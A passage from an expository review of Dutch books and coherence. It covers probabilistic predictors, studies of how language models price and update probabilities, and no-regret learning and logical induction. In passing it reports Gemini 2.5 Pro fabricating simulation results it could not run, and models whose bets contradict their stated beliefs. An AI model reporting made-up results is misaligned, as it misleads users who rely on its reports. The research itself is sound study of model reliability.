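The second score does not always help. In a variant with less random noise in the data, it did no better than random choice. The approximation's uncertainty estimates were badly wrong, and removing the conflict between two forecasts does little good if both are inaccurate.

#### Eight approximations on 1,000 problems

The largest experiment used 1,000 artificial classification problems generated by random neural networks. Each predictor saw 24 examples, then scored ten possible batches of five more in two ways. Reason and colleagues compared eight approximate methods with nearly exact conditioning. With nearly exact conditioning, both scores always led to the same choice of batch. With the approximate methods, the choices differed in 26% to 80% of decisions, and on average choosing by the first score led to less accurate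 forecasts.

Ψ was a good guide to how much incoherence distorted the scores. Within each problem, the ranking of the eight methods by Ψ correlated with their ranking by distortion, at 0.73 on average. But a distortion changes the decision only if it differs between batches and is large compared with the gap between the best batches' scores.

The table shows five of the methods. "Initial error" and "cost of a disagreement" both use Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. "Cost of a disagreement" is how much worse the first score's choice turned out than the second's, averaged over the decisions where they differed.

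| Method | Ψ | Scores disagree | Cost of a disagreement | Initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on similar problems | 0.010 | 26% | 0.0035 | 0.168 |
| Laplace approximation (diagonal) | 0.047 | 38% | 0.027 | 0.269 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.030 | 0.362 |
| IVON | 0.006 | 28% | 0.030 | 0.366 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.056 | 0.478 |

Bayes by backprop and IVON are approximations that treat the network's parameters as independent. Monte Carlo dropout averages forecasts made with random parts of the network switched off. IVON has the lowest Ψ in the table, but its disagreements cost slightly more than those of the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation has eight times IVON's Ψ and a smaller initial error.

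Reason and colleagues conclude that incoherence shows how susceptible a predictor's decisions are, while accuracy mainly determines the size of the loss. Across the eight methods, the average loss from a disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with initial error and 0.24 with Ψ. Across individual disagreements, the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.01. Accuracy therefore predicts a method's average loss much better than the loss from a single decision, though the 0.90 correlation comes from only eight methods. Choosing by the first score was also better in 37–49% of disagreements, so incoherence often did no harm.

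A third score, which measures how far the later forecasts are expected to diverge from today's, disagreed with the second in only 1–20% of decisions. Small conflicts between the forecasts affect this score much less than they affect the first. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing a different formula, without making the predictor coherent.

#### Accuracy and a bettor's average winnings

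Accuracy matters even more to a bettor who wants to win on average and does not need a guarantee. Suppose a bettor repeatedly divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to one predictor's probabilities, and bets at prices equal to a second predictor's probabilities. Each round, the logarithm of the bettor's money grows on average by the second predictor's average log loss minus the first's.

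On a dataset of Australian credit applications, Reason and colleagues report a log loss of 0.21 for the better TabPFN variant and 0.36 for logistic regression. A bettor who used TabPFN's probabilities to bet at logistic regression's prices would grow their money by about 16% per applicant. The comparison is rough, because TabPFN's figure comes from one split of the data and logistic regression's is an average over ten. The bettor would be using the less coherent predictor to win money from the more coherent one, since TabPFN has a Ψ of 0.19 on this dataset and logistic regression has a Ψ of 0.007.

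## How language models revise probabilities as they read

A predictor for tabular data returns a probability distribution, so a bettor knows its price. A language model returns text, and different ways of getting a probability from it may give different probabilities for the same question.

### What counts as a language model's price

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Researchers get a probability for A in one of three ways:

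- They ask for a probability and read the number that the model writes.
- They ask a question with a one-token answer, such as T or F, and read the probability that the model gives to T.
- They ask the same question many times, and either count how often the answer is T or average the numbers.

The probability a model gives a token can differ from the probability it states in writing, even if the model makes no mistake. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, and a user asks for a prediction of the next toss. The best guess is heads every time, so a model trained to guess well should give the token "heads" a probability close to 1. If the user asked for the probability of heads instead, the same model might write 0.75.

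*BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how flattery distorts a model's probabilities, defines "belief" as the probability that researchers elicit from the model, without assuming that this probability matches anything inside it. The same definition suits a bettor, who only needs to know the probability at which the model, or the software that runs it, will trade.

If the probability a model gives for an event varies at random, a bettor can ask for it twice, then buy a bet on the event at the lower price and sell it at the higher one. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths collected repeated judgments of the same events from language models. The models' answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale, as people's answers do.

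Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so it can make later answers consistent with them. A new conversation starts without those answers unless the software stores a memory of them.

### Conflicting prices before any evidence arrives

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns. They drew 100 stock-date pairs from the second half of 2025 and, for each pair, showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked how likely the return was to fall in each range and in each combination of two or three ranges, 14 events in all. The models answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places.

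Andrews and Sarkar treated these answers as prices and had a computer find the bets with the highest guaranteed profit. Let bᵢ be the number of unit bets that the bettor buys on event i at price pᵢ, with a negative number for a sale. The bettor's profit in a given outcome is the sum of

bᵢ × (Mᵢ – pᵢ),

where Mᵢ is 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The computer maximises the lowest profit over all outcomes, with the total of the bets bought and sold limited to one unit. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve exactly, so it finds a Dutch book whenever one exists.

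In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167, more than their sum. The bettor buys a bet on each narrow range and sells one on the combined range, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it wins. The payoffs cancel whatever the outcome, and the bettor keeps the difference in price, 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Mistral figure is about what a bettor could win from a model that gave both an event and its opposite a probability of 0.7. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

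Andrews and Sarkar then added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark about having had coffee that morning, to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Most of the seven notes made the answers less coherent, and the worst raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Of the most harmful notes, one expressed optimism and another mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A hint of 70% might reduce coherence by pulling the probabilities of an event and its opposite toward the same number.

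Giving the model a count of past returns in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself made them less coherent. Asking all 14 questions at once removed almost all the incoherence. Averaging over five repeats helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. The incoherence therefore came mainly from how the model treated different questions, not from randomness.

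In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast between separate and shared conversations. They took questions about future events from a forecasting benchmark and looked for three kinds of Dutch book. A model might give different probabilities to two wordings of the same event, give an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, or give a set of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities that don't add up to 1. They tried ten scenarios of each kind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

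When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book more than half the time. When the questions shared a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. This is evidence that these two models can apply the rules when they see the related questions together, but it is less reassuring for deployments where they answer different users in separate conversations.

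The bets in both studies are simultaneous and hypothetical. They matter for learning because the theorem about conditioning assumes that today's prices follow the rules of probability. If they don't, a bettor can exploit the model without waiting for evidence. Updating also becomes harder to measure, because a model's price for "A and e" divided by its price for e may differ from the probability it states for A given e. In that case, there is no single old conditional probability to compare with the new price.

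### An early test of in-context learning

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input, and several researchers have proposed that they do so by approximate conditioning. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested this claim in 2024 with the martingale condition and rejected it. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), their tests used artificial data, such as sequences of zeros and ones, whose order carries no information. An agent that conditions on such data must give the next toss of a coin the same probability of heads as it expects, on average, to give the toss after that, but the models they tested did not do this.

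A model that fails this test is not necessarily open to a Dutch book, because toss 11 and toss 12 are different events and an agent may coherently expect the coin to change between them. The bettor can profit only if the model's prices for the two tosses are the same today and its price for toss 12 after seeing toss 11 will be different on average. The test also predates the models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the most favourable later results depend on those models.

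### Updates compared with the model's own probabilities

One way to measure updating is to ask the model for its prior probabilities and likelihoods, compute the new probability with Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the new probability the model gives. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this using the probabilities that models assign to phrases. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers".

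Imran and colleagues' expected update is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the model assigns to the evidence after each of two authors' names. The observed update is the change in the log odds between the two authors when the evidence comes before the name. The two updates are equal if the model follows Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues call the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient and compute it over 6,460 comparisons.

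The tested models came from five families, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters. All had been trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Larger models scored higher in almost every case, with the coefficient rising from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5.

A model can have a high coefficient and still make updates of the wrong size. On average, even the best of these models moved less than half as far as Bayes' rule required. An agent that starts with the prices in the barometer example and always moves its log odds half as far as it should has a coefficient of 1. Its price for A goes from $0.55 to $0.69 after e and to $0.42 after not-e, where conditioning gives $0.80 and $0.30. A bettor who can trade "A and e" can still be certain of winning about 12 cents per unit bet on A.

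Imran and colleagues could not explain the small updates, but found that they were linked to how improbable the evidence phrases were as text. This suggests that part of the shortfall comes from using the probability of a phrase in place of the probability of the claim it expresses.

#### Medical records and market bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) studied seven assistants, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes, allowing only T or F as an answer. They then revealed the other measurements and asked again. They also asked how probable the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second answer should have been.

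The average squared gap between the calculated and actual probabilities was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a typical gap of 24 percentage points. For the other models it was between 0.11 and 0.25, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a typical gap of 50 points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though the model had more information by then.

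The one-token answers probably exaggerate the problem. A model asked to classify a patient can reasonably answer T whenever diabetes is more likely than not, just as a good guesser always calls heads on the biased coin. A small change in the evidence could then move the probability of T from near 0 to near 1. The calculated answer also depends on the model's probabilities for the measurements, which may be wrong or conflict with its other answers.

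In another experiment, Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in line with their stated probabilities. They took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, told each model the market's probability, and asked it to place the bet that would maximise a stated goal. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Yet the same models tended to choose the same sides when the goal changed, so their bets were not random.

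A Dutch book built from a model's stated probabilities can fail because the model may not bet according to them. For example, a model may give an event a probability of 0.6 but not buy a $1 bet on it at $0.55. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats agreement between beliefs and actions as a separate requirement from agreement among the beliefs, and points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability. The bettor can collect the profits computed by the linear program only if software makes the model bet according to its stated probabilities.

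#### When departures from Bayes' rule help

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having a model take in evidence and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, a quantity called the "information processing gap". According to Filbry and colleagues, the model chose among four fixed hypotheses, and its own priors and likelihoods determined the correct update.

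Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities for the evidence are wrong. A model may have learned to respond well to a symptom without being able to estimate accurately how common it is among patients with each disease. If the model then conditioned exactly, using those wrong estimates, its answers would get worse.

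By contrast, Pal and colleagues found that calculated answers were better than direct ones for most of their models. The two results are compatible because a calculated answer can only be as good as the likelihoods the model supplies for that task.

### Updates compared with a known answer

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own likelihoods by generating the evidence from a process they control. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven assistants from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model saw 100 coin tosses one at a time and had to predict the next toss after each. The correct probability of heads, if every bias was equally likely at the start, is

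(1 + heads so far)/(2 + tosses so far).

The models' probabilities moved in the right direction, but smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues asked for a prediction and then read the probability of the token for heads, so the larger models may partly have been picking the more likely side instead of overestimating the coin's bias.

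In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from similar data. They found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule as tosses accumulate, and that most of the error comes from a poor prior about the coin. A poor prior alone does not expose an agent to a sure loss. Comparing a model with someone else's prior therefore counts some errors that a bettor could exploit only by knowing more about the coin than the model does.

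In another task, Samanta and colleagues described four types of film viewer and showed the model 50 ratings by a new viewer. The model had to identify the viewer's type and predict their rating of one more film. The table gives the average total variation distance from the correct distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Viewer's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
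| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type, but their forecasts of the next rating were further from the correct ones. Part of this error is unavoidable, because the models were given only each type's average ratings, while the reference calculation used the full distributions. That cannot explain why the forecasts got worse as identification improved. For an agent that obeys the laws of probability, the forecast of a rating is the average of the forecasts for each type, weighted by the types' probabilities. A model that updates its beliefs about the viewer's type without updating its rating forecast to match may be offering bets at prices that conflict with each other.

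### What reasoning and code change

Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update their probabilities, with and without the long written reasoning that newer models can produce before answering. In one task, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They compared the probabilities the model gave each candidate animal with those that follow from its own judgments about each separate answer.

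The other task, ProteinWorld, used proteins with made-up names and properties. The model received each protein's starting probability, a full statistical description of every property and experiment, and all the results so far. It then had to give each protein's new probability.

Five open models took both tests without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 35B. After a few experiments, all of them gave probabilities far from the correct ones. At the end, the probability they gave the right animal or protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments.

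Three of the five models could also use reasoning, which helped all three. Their answers were close to exact in the version of ProteinWorld that can be solved with a formula. In the animal game, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In one example, four proteins are equally likely before a single measurement. The correct probabilities after it are 0.967 for one protein, 0.033 for another and almost zero for the other two. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the first two 0.643 and 0.357. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula, calculated each likelihood and got the right answer, then rechecked its arithmetic for thousands of tokens.

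In the harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so people usually estimate them by simulating many cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but it had no way to run code and sometimes reported made-up results. The table shows one example, with probabilities rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
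|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

The model's probabilities exposed it most to betting losses when it was told not to simulate. An agent that assigns Somatoplexin a probability of zero will give away bets on it, and conditioning can never raise that probability. When the model used code, it wrote a correct simulation and came within about 1.5 percentage points of every correct answer.

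*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) gives independent support for the effect. It reports that extended reasoning greatly improved how models drew conclusions from evidence but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to collect.

### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in which models they tested, how they read off a probability and what they compared it with.

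| Study | Models | Probability taken from | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Text predictors, up to 15 billion parameters | Tokens of a phrase | The model's own prior and likelihoods |
| Pal and colleagues | Seven assistants | Mainly one-token answers | The model's own prior and likelihoods |
| Samanta and colleagues | Seven assistants, 3 to 70 billion parameters | One-token answers | The exact answer, for coins and films |
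| Filbry and colleagues, animals | Five models, three also with reasoning | Ratings of each candidate | The model's own likelihoods |
| Filbry and colleagues, proteins | The same five, and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probabilities for all the proteins | The exact answer, from a supplied prior and likelihoods |

Imran and colleagues found updates that were too small, while Samanta and colleagues found that larger models often overshot. The later stages of training may account for some of this difference. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities matched actual frequencies closely before those stages and less closely after them, and Samanta and colleagues cite this change as a possible source of the overconfidence they saw. The wording of the coin question may also contribute to the difference.

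Filbry and colleagues' best results come from a task that supplies every number Bayes' rule needs. The model also sees the original prior and the whole list of results each time, so it can redo the full calculation instead of updating its previous answer. Success on this task shows that the model can do the mathematics of conditioning. In most practical questions, such as whether a company will default after a bad quarter, the model must find the likelihoods itself.

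Reasoning models do less well when they have to do this. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes models that choose experiments using background knowledge instead of a stated prior. The models overreacted to new data, and after the first update most of their prior opinion seemed to be gone. Later updates were closer to the right size.

One of the measures behind this finding compares how far a probability moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. For a yes-or-no question, movement is usually measured by the squared change in the probability p, and uncertainty by p × (1 – p). In the barometer example, the agent that conditions moves from 0.55 to either 0.80 or 0.30, a squared change of 0.0625 in both cases. Its uncertainty falls from 0.2475 to an average of 0.185, also by 0.0625. Under the rule that gives 0.60 and 0.30, the average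 movement is 0.0325 but uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.0225, which suggests overreaction.

An agent that ignores all evidence passes this test, as it does other tests of the martingale condition. If the test uses real data instead of the model's own predictions, an agent that conditions within a wrong model can fail it, so excess movement in an agent's probabilities does not by itself show that the agent is open to a Dutch book.

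None of the five main studies staged a Dutch book made of bets at different times. Andrews and Sarkar built their Dutch books from simultaneous bets, as did Filbry and colleagues, and Pal and colleagues had models bet on single questions at a market's price. The measurements of updating therefore show deviation, but not that a sequence of bets could exploit it.

A sequential test would need few new tools. A tester could ask for the prices of e and "A and e" in separate conversations, then add e to the input and ask for the price of A. If the answers were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, Lewis's trades would win 10 cents. The linear program could also search for such trades if it included later bets that cost and pay nothing unless e is true. The tester could learn the model's updating rule in advance by trying each possible observation on a copy of the model.

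### How prices drift during a conversation

A model's answer also depends on features of the conversation that are not evidence about A. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games with hidden information. It reports that models' updates are approximately Bayesian at first, but that the coefficient declines as the game goes on. This holds for both the models' stated beliefs and the beliefs that researchers read from their internal activity.

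Samanta and colleagues compared models that read an account of a dispute with models that received the same facts in conversation with a simulated participant. The models in conversation were less likely to blame that participant, especially early on. In the larger models, the difference shrank as more facts came out. In a medical task with a patient who described the symptoms accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower in conversation.

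A model's own answers can affect its later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* reports an experiment in which a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers left in the input. Those answers gave no new information about the question, but in the early rounds the model's probabilities drifted in ways that violated the martingale condition.

A model's probabilities can also depend on the order in which it reads the evidence. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* that models act like Bayesian learners only on average over the possible orders, but a bettor trades with a model that has seen one particular order. If two orders of the same facts lead the model to price the same bet at $0.60 and $0.70, the bettor can open two conversations, buy at $0.60 in one and sell at $0.70 in the other.

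The rule a language model uses to update its probabilities depends partly on its prompt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models can accurately imitate several non-Bayesian ways of updating when a prompt describes them. Prompts that asked for Bayesian updating worked less well, and every model still deviated from it. A bettor who can add to the prompt may therefore be able to choose part of the update rule.

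### Training models to update coherently

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes how Linlu Qiu and colleagues, including van Steenkiste and Linzen, trained language models to copy a system that conditions correctly. In the task, a recommendation assistant must infer what a user likes from a series of choices. The researchers built an optimal Bayesian model of this task and trained language models to match its predictions, including the uncertain ones it makes early on.

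Samanta and colleagues accept that this improves recommendations, but point out that the evaluation mainly tests whether the trained model makes the same choices as the Bayesian assistant. Two agents can recommend the same flight while giving it probabilities of 0.55 and 0.9. A bettor could exploit that difference, but a test of choices would not detect it.

Another approach is to penalise incoherence directly. Andrews has proposed using theorems like de Finetti's to train models as well as to evaluate them. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the bettor's profit, as calculated by their linear program, as a training signal. A developer would ask a model a group of related questions and reward it for giving probabilities that let the bettor win less. Nobody would need to know the answers, so the method would also work for events that haven't happened yet. Andrews and Sarkar do not report having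 trained a model this way.

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions together, which gives some reason to hope that training might teach a model to consider the related questions even when a user asks only one. But a reward based only on prices given at the same time would not teach the model to update correctly, because an agent that ignores every observation can have perfectly coherent prices each day. The reward would have to include prices from before and after the model sees evidence.

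It would also have to include accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A model could earn the full reward for coherence by becoming equally dogmatic, and a bettor with ordinary knowledge of the stock market would then win far more from it than any Dutch book could guarantee.

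## Learning rules with proven limits on an opponent's winnings

A coherent model can lose heavily to a better-informed bettor. Some learning rules limit such losses even if the learner's model is wrong. Their guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent has chosen to maximize the learner's losses.

### Conditioning on a list of forecasters

Suppose an agent has a list of N forecasters, each of which gives a probability for every possible next outcome. The agent starts by treating them as equally likely to be right, then conditions on each outcome. Let Pᵢ be the probability that forecaster i gives to the whole sequence of outcomes that occurs. The agent's own probability for that sequence, M, is the average of these:

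M = (P₁ + … + Pₙ)/N ≥ P(best)/N, so –ln M ≤ –ln P(best) + ln N.

The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln N. With ten forecasters, this bound is 2.30 nats (units of natural logarithm), regardless of the number of rounds.

The same inequality limits a bettor's winnings. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and always divides their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to one forecaster's probabilities. Each round multiplies the money by the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome divided by the agent's. The bettor ends with Pᵢ/M dollars, which is at most N. With ten forecasters, a bettor who follows any one of them can therefore never turn $1 into more than $10.

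A bettor who uses a forecaster that is not on the agent's list faces no such limit. For example, against the agent that allowed only four chances of heads (0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9), a bettor who uses 0.5 turns $1 into about $31 after 100 tosses with 50 heads, and about $237 after 200 tosses with 100 heads. Adding 0.5 to the agent's list would cap the bettor's money at $5.

A longer list of forecasters covers more bettors but protects less against each one. With a million forecasters, the extra log loss is at most 13.8 nats, but a loss that size would let a bettor turn $1 into $1 million.

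### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

An agent may also have to choose between actions, such as accepting or refusing a bet. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, gives each option a weight proportional to exp(–ηL), where L is the option's total loss so far and η is a fixed step size. The agent picks an option at random according to these weights, or divides its stake in proportion to them. If the losses are log losses and η is 1, the weights equal the probabilities that conditioning would give.

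Suppose each loss is between 0 and 1. The limit on regret follows in three steps:

1. Let W be the sum of exp(–ηL) over all the options. It starts at N and ends no lower than exp(–η × the best option's total loss).
2. If Hedge's average loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies W by at most exp(–ηℓ + η²/8). This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities.
3. Combining these over T rounds and taking logarithms gives regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

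The best step size is η = √(8 ln N/T), which limits total regret to √(T ln N/2). With 10,000 rounds and ten options, η is about 0.043 and total regret is at most about 107, an average of roughly 1% of the largest possible loss per round.

An agent that trades bets can include refusing every offer among its options. If it can't win or lose more than 50 cents in any round, its expected total loss over 10,000 rounds is at most $107, whatever the bettor does. An agent that fell for the Dutch book in the running example every round would lose $1,000.

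### An opponent who knows the algorithm

Hedge's next move depends on the options' past losses, which the opponent can influence. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) illustrates this with penalty kicks. Suppose a goalkeeper saves every shot when he dives the right way and no others. If he always dived to whichever side turned out better overall, he would concede at most 5,000 goals in 10,000 kicks. A goalkeeper who uses Hedge has a regret of at most 59, so he concedes at most 5,059 on average, even against a kicker who knows his algorithm.

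The kicker can win part of that margin by alternating sides. After a kick to the left, the goalkeeper dives left with probability of about 0.506, and the kicker shoots right. That evens the record, so the goalkeeper's next dive is equally likely to go either way. The kicker scores about 5,029 goals, 29 more than against a goalkeeper who always dives at random.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that errors in the learner's record of past payoffs generally do not protect it. Under certain conditions on the errors and the learner's response, an opponent can win an extra amount that grows like √T, even if the step size shrinks over time in the usual way. But an opponent who plays the same strategy throughout can gain only a bounded amount.

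These limits depend on the game being zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, as it is with bets. When the two sides' interests are not directly opposed, low regret for the learner does not limit the opponent's gains in the same way. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, give a game that shows this. Slightly simplified, it has the following payoffs, with the opponent's first:

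| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | –2, –1 | –2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, –1 | –2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could earn per round if it had to commit publicly to one mixture of Top and Bottom and the learner gave its best reply. In this game it is zero. The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

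Now suppose they play 10,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the option with the highest total payoff so far. Hedge does approximately this. The opponent plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second:

- In the first 5,000 rounds, the learner plays Left and builds up a total of 500. The opponent earns nothing.
- In the next 500 rounds, Left loses 1 each time, but its total is still the highest, so the learner keeps playing it.
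- In the last 4,500 rounds, the learner plays Right, whose total is zero. Middle would now be better, but its total is still negative because it would have lost 5,000 in the first half. The opponent earns 2 per round, or 9,000 in all.

The learner ends with a total of zero. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned zero, and always playing Left would have lost 4,500. The learner's regret is therefore zero, even though the opponent manipulated it throughout. Hedge switches more gradually, which reduces the opponent's winnings, but the reduction becomes a negligible share of those winnings in longer games.

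#### A stronger guarantee

Swap regret can detect this manipulation. It measures how much more the learner could have earned by picking a replacement for each option and playing it every time it had played that option. In the example, playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned the learner another 4,500. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the opponent's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with the stronger guarantee that average swap regret shrinks to zero.

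With only two options, low regret implies low swap regret, so a manipulation like this one requires at least three options. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can get close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, including one with low swap regret.

Finding the best manipulation can be hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan against a broad class of learners, including Hedge, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved a similar result for Hedge in 2025. This is weak protection in practice, because the games in the 2026 proof grow with the number of rounds, and the plan in the small game above took no searching. In a zero-sum game, the opponent doesn't need to plan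 ahead, because choosing the best reply to the learner's current weights in each round comes within the learner's regret limit of the best possible plan.

These opponents know the learner's payoffs and algorithm. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers opponents who have to explore first. It suggests that a learner might act against the opponent's exploration as long as its regret stays within a budget it sets itself.

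An agent that only trades bets is safe from large-scale manipulation of this kind, but one with other aims may not be. In 2018, Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who repeatedly auctions goods to a no-regret buyer. If the buyer uses an algorithm like Hedge, the seller can design auctions that earn more per round than the best single auction would.

### Logical induction

Hedge protects an agent only relative to a list of options. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) instead consider every trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently. They developed their theory for uncertainty about mathematics, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because an agent that obeys its laws must be certain of every logical truth.

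In their model, the agent posts prices every day for bets on mathematical sentences, while a separate process gradually publishes proofs. A trader is a strategy that uses the history of prices to decide what to buy and sell each day. The trader's daily computing time may grow only polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the number of days elapsed.

Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings each day in every case that the published proofs leave open. A trader exploits the agent if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

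For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one bet on it every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. It then gains $0.50 a day forever, so it exploits the agent.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Each day, it combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true.

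Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously as prices change. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below $0.50. A trader that bought it below $0.50 and sold it otherwise would win at every price. But if the trader's orders must shrink smoothly to zero between buying and selling, there is a price at which it does not trade.

A logical inductor can still lose any finite amount. A trader that wins $1 million and then stops does not count as exploiting it, because the trader's winnings have a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that most of their guarantees apply only in the long run and that their bounds on how long that takes are poor. They also call the algorithm impractical.

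#### Changes of mind without new evidence

A logical inductor can change its prices without conditioning. It may change them because a calculation has finished, even though it has observed nothing that it had priced in advance. Its prices on a given day may also break the laws of probability, as long as they obey them in the limit. If it does condition on a new axiom, it remains a logical inductor for the theory with that axiom added.

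Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* uses this theory to defend Richard Jeffrey's view that beliefs can change rationally without conditioning. Like van Fraassen, Demski thinks Lewis's Dutch book supports conditioning only for an agent that knows its own future response. An agent that has to think longer to reach an answer can't know that answer in advance, which gives van Fraassen's agent a good reason for having no rule.

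Demski also points out that conditioning allows some losses that logical induction rules out. Take the earlier agent that allows a fair coin only two chances of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. If it starts by treating them as equally likely, a trader can make money from its price for a bet on 0.75:

- Whenever tails are one ahead, the price is $0.25, and the trader buys.
- When heads are next one ahead, the price is $0.75, and the trader sells for a profit of 50 cents.

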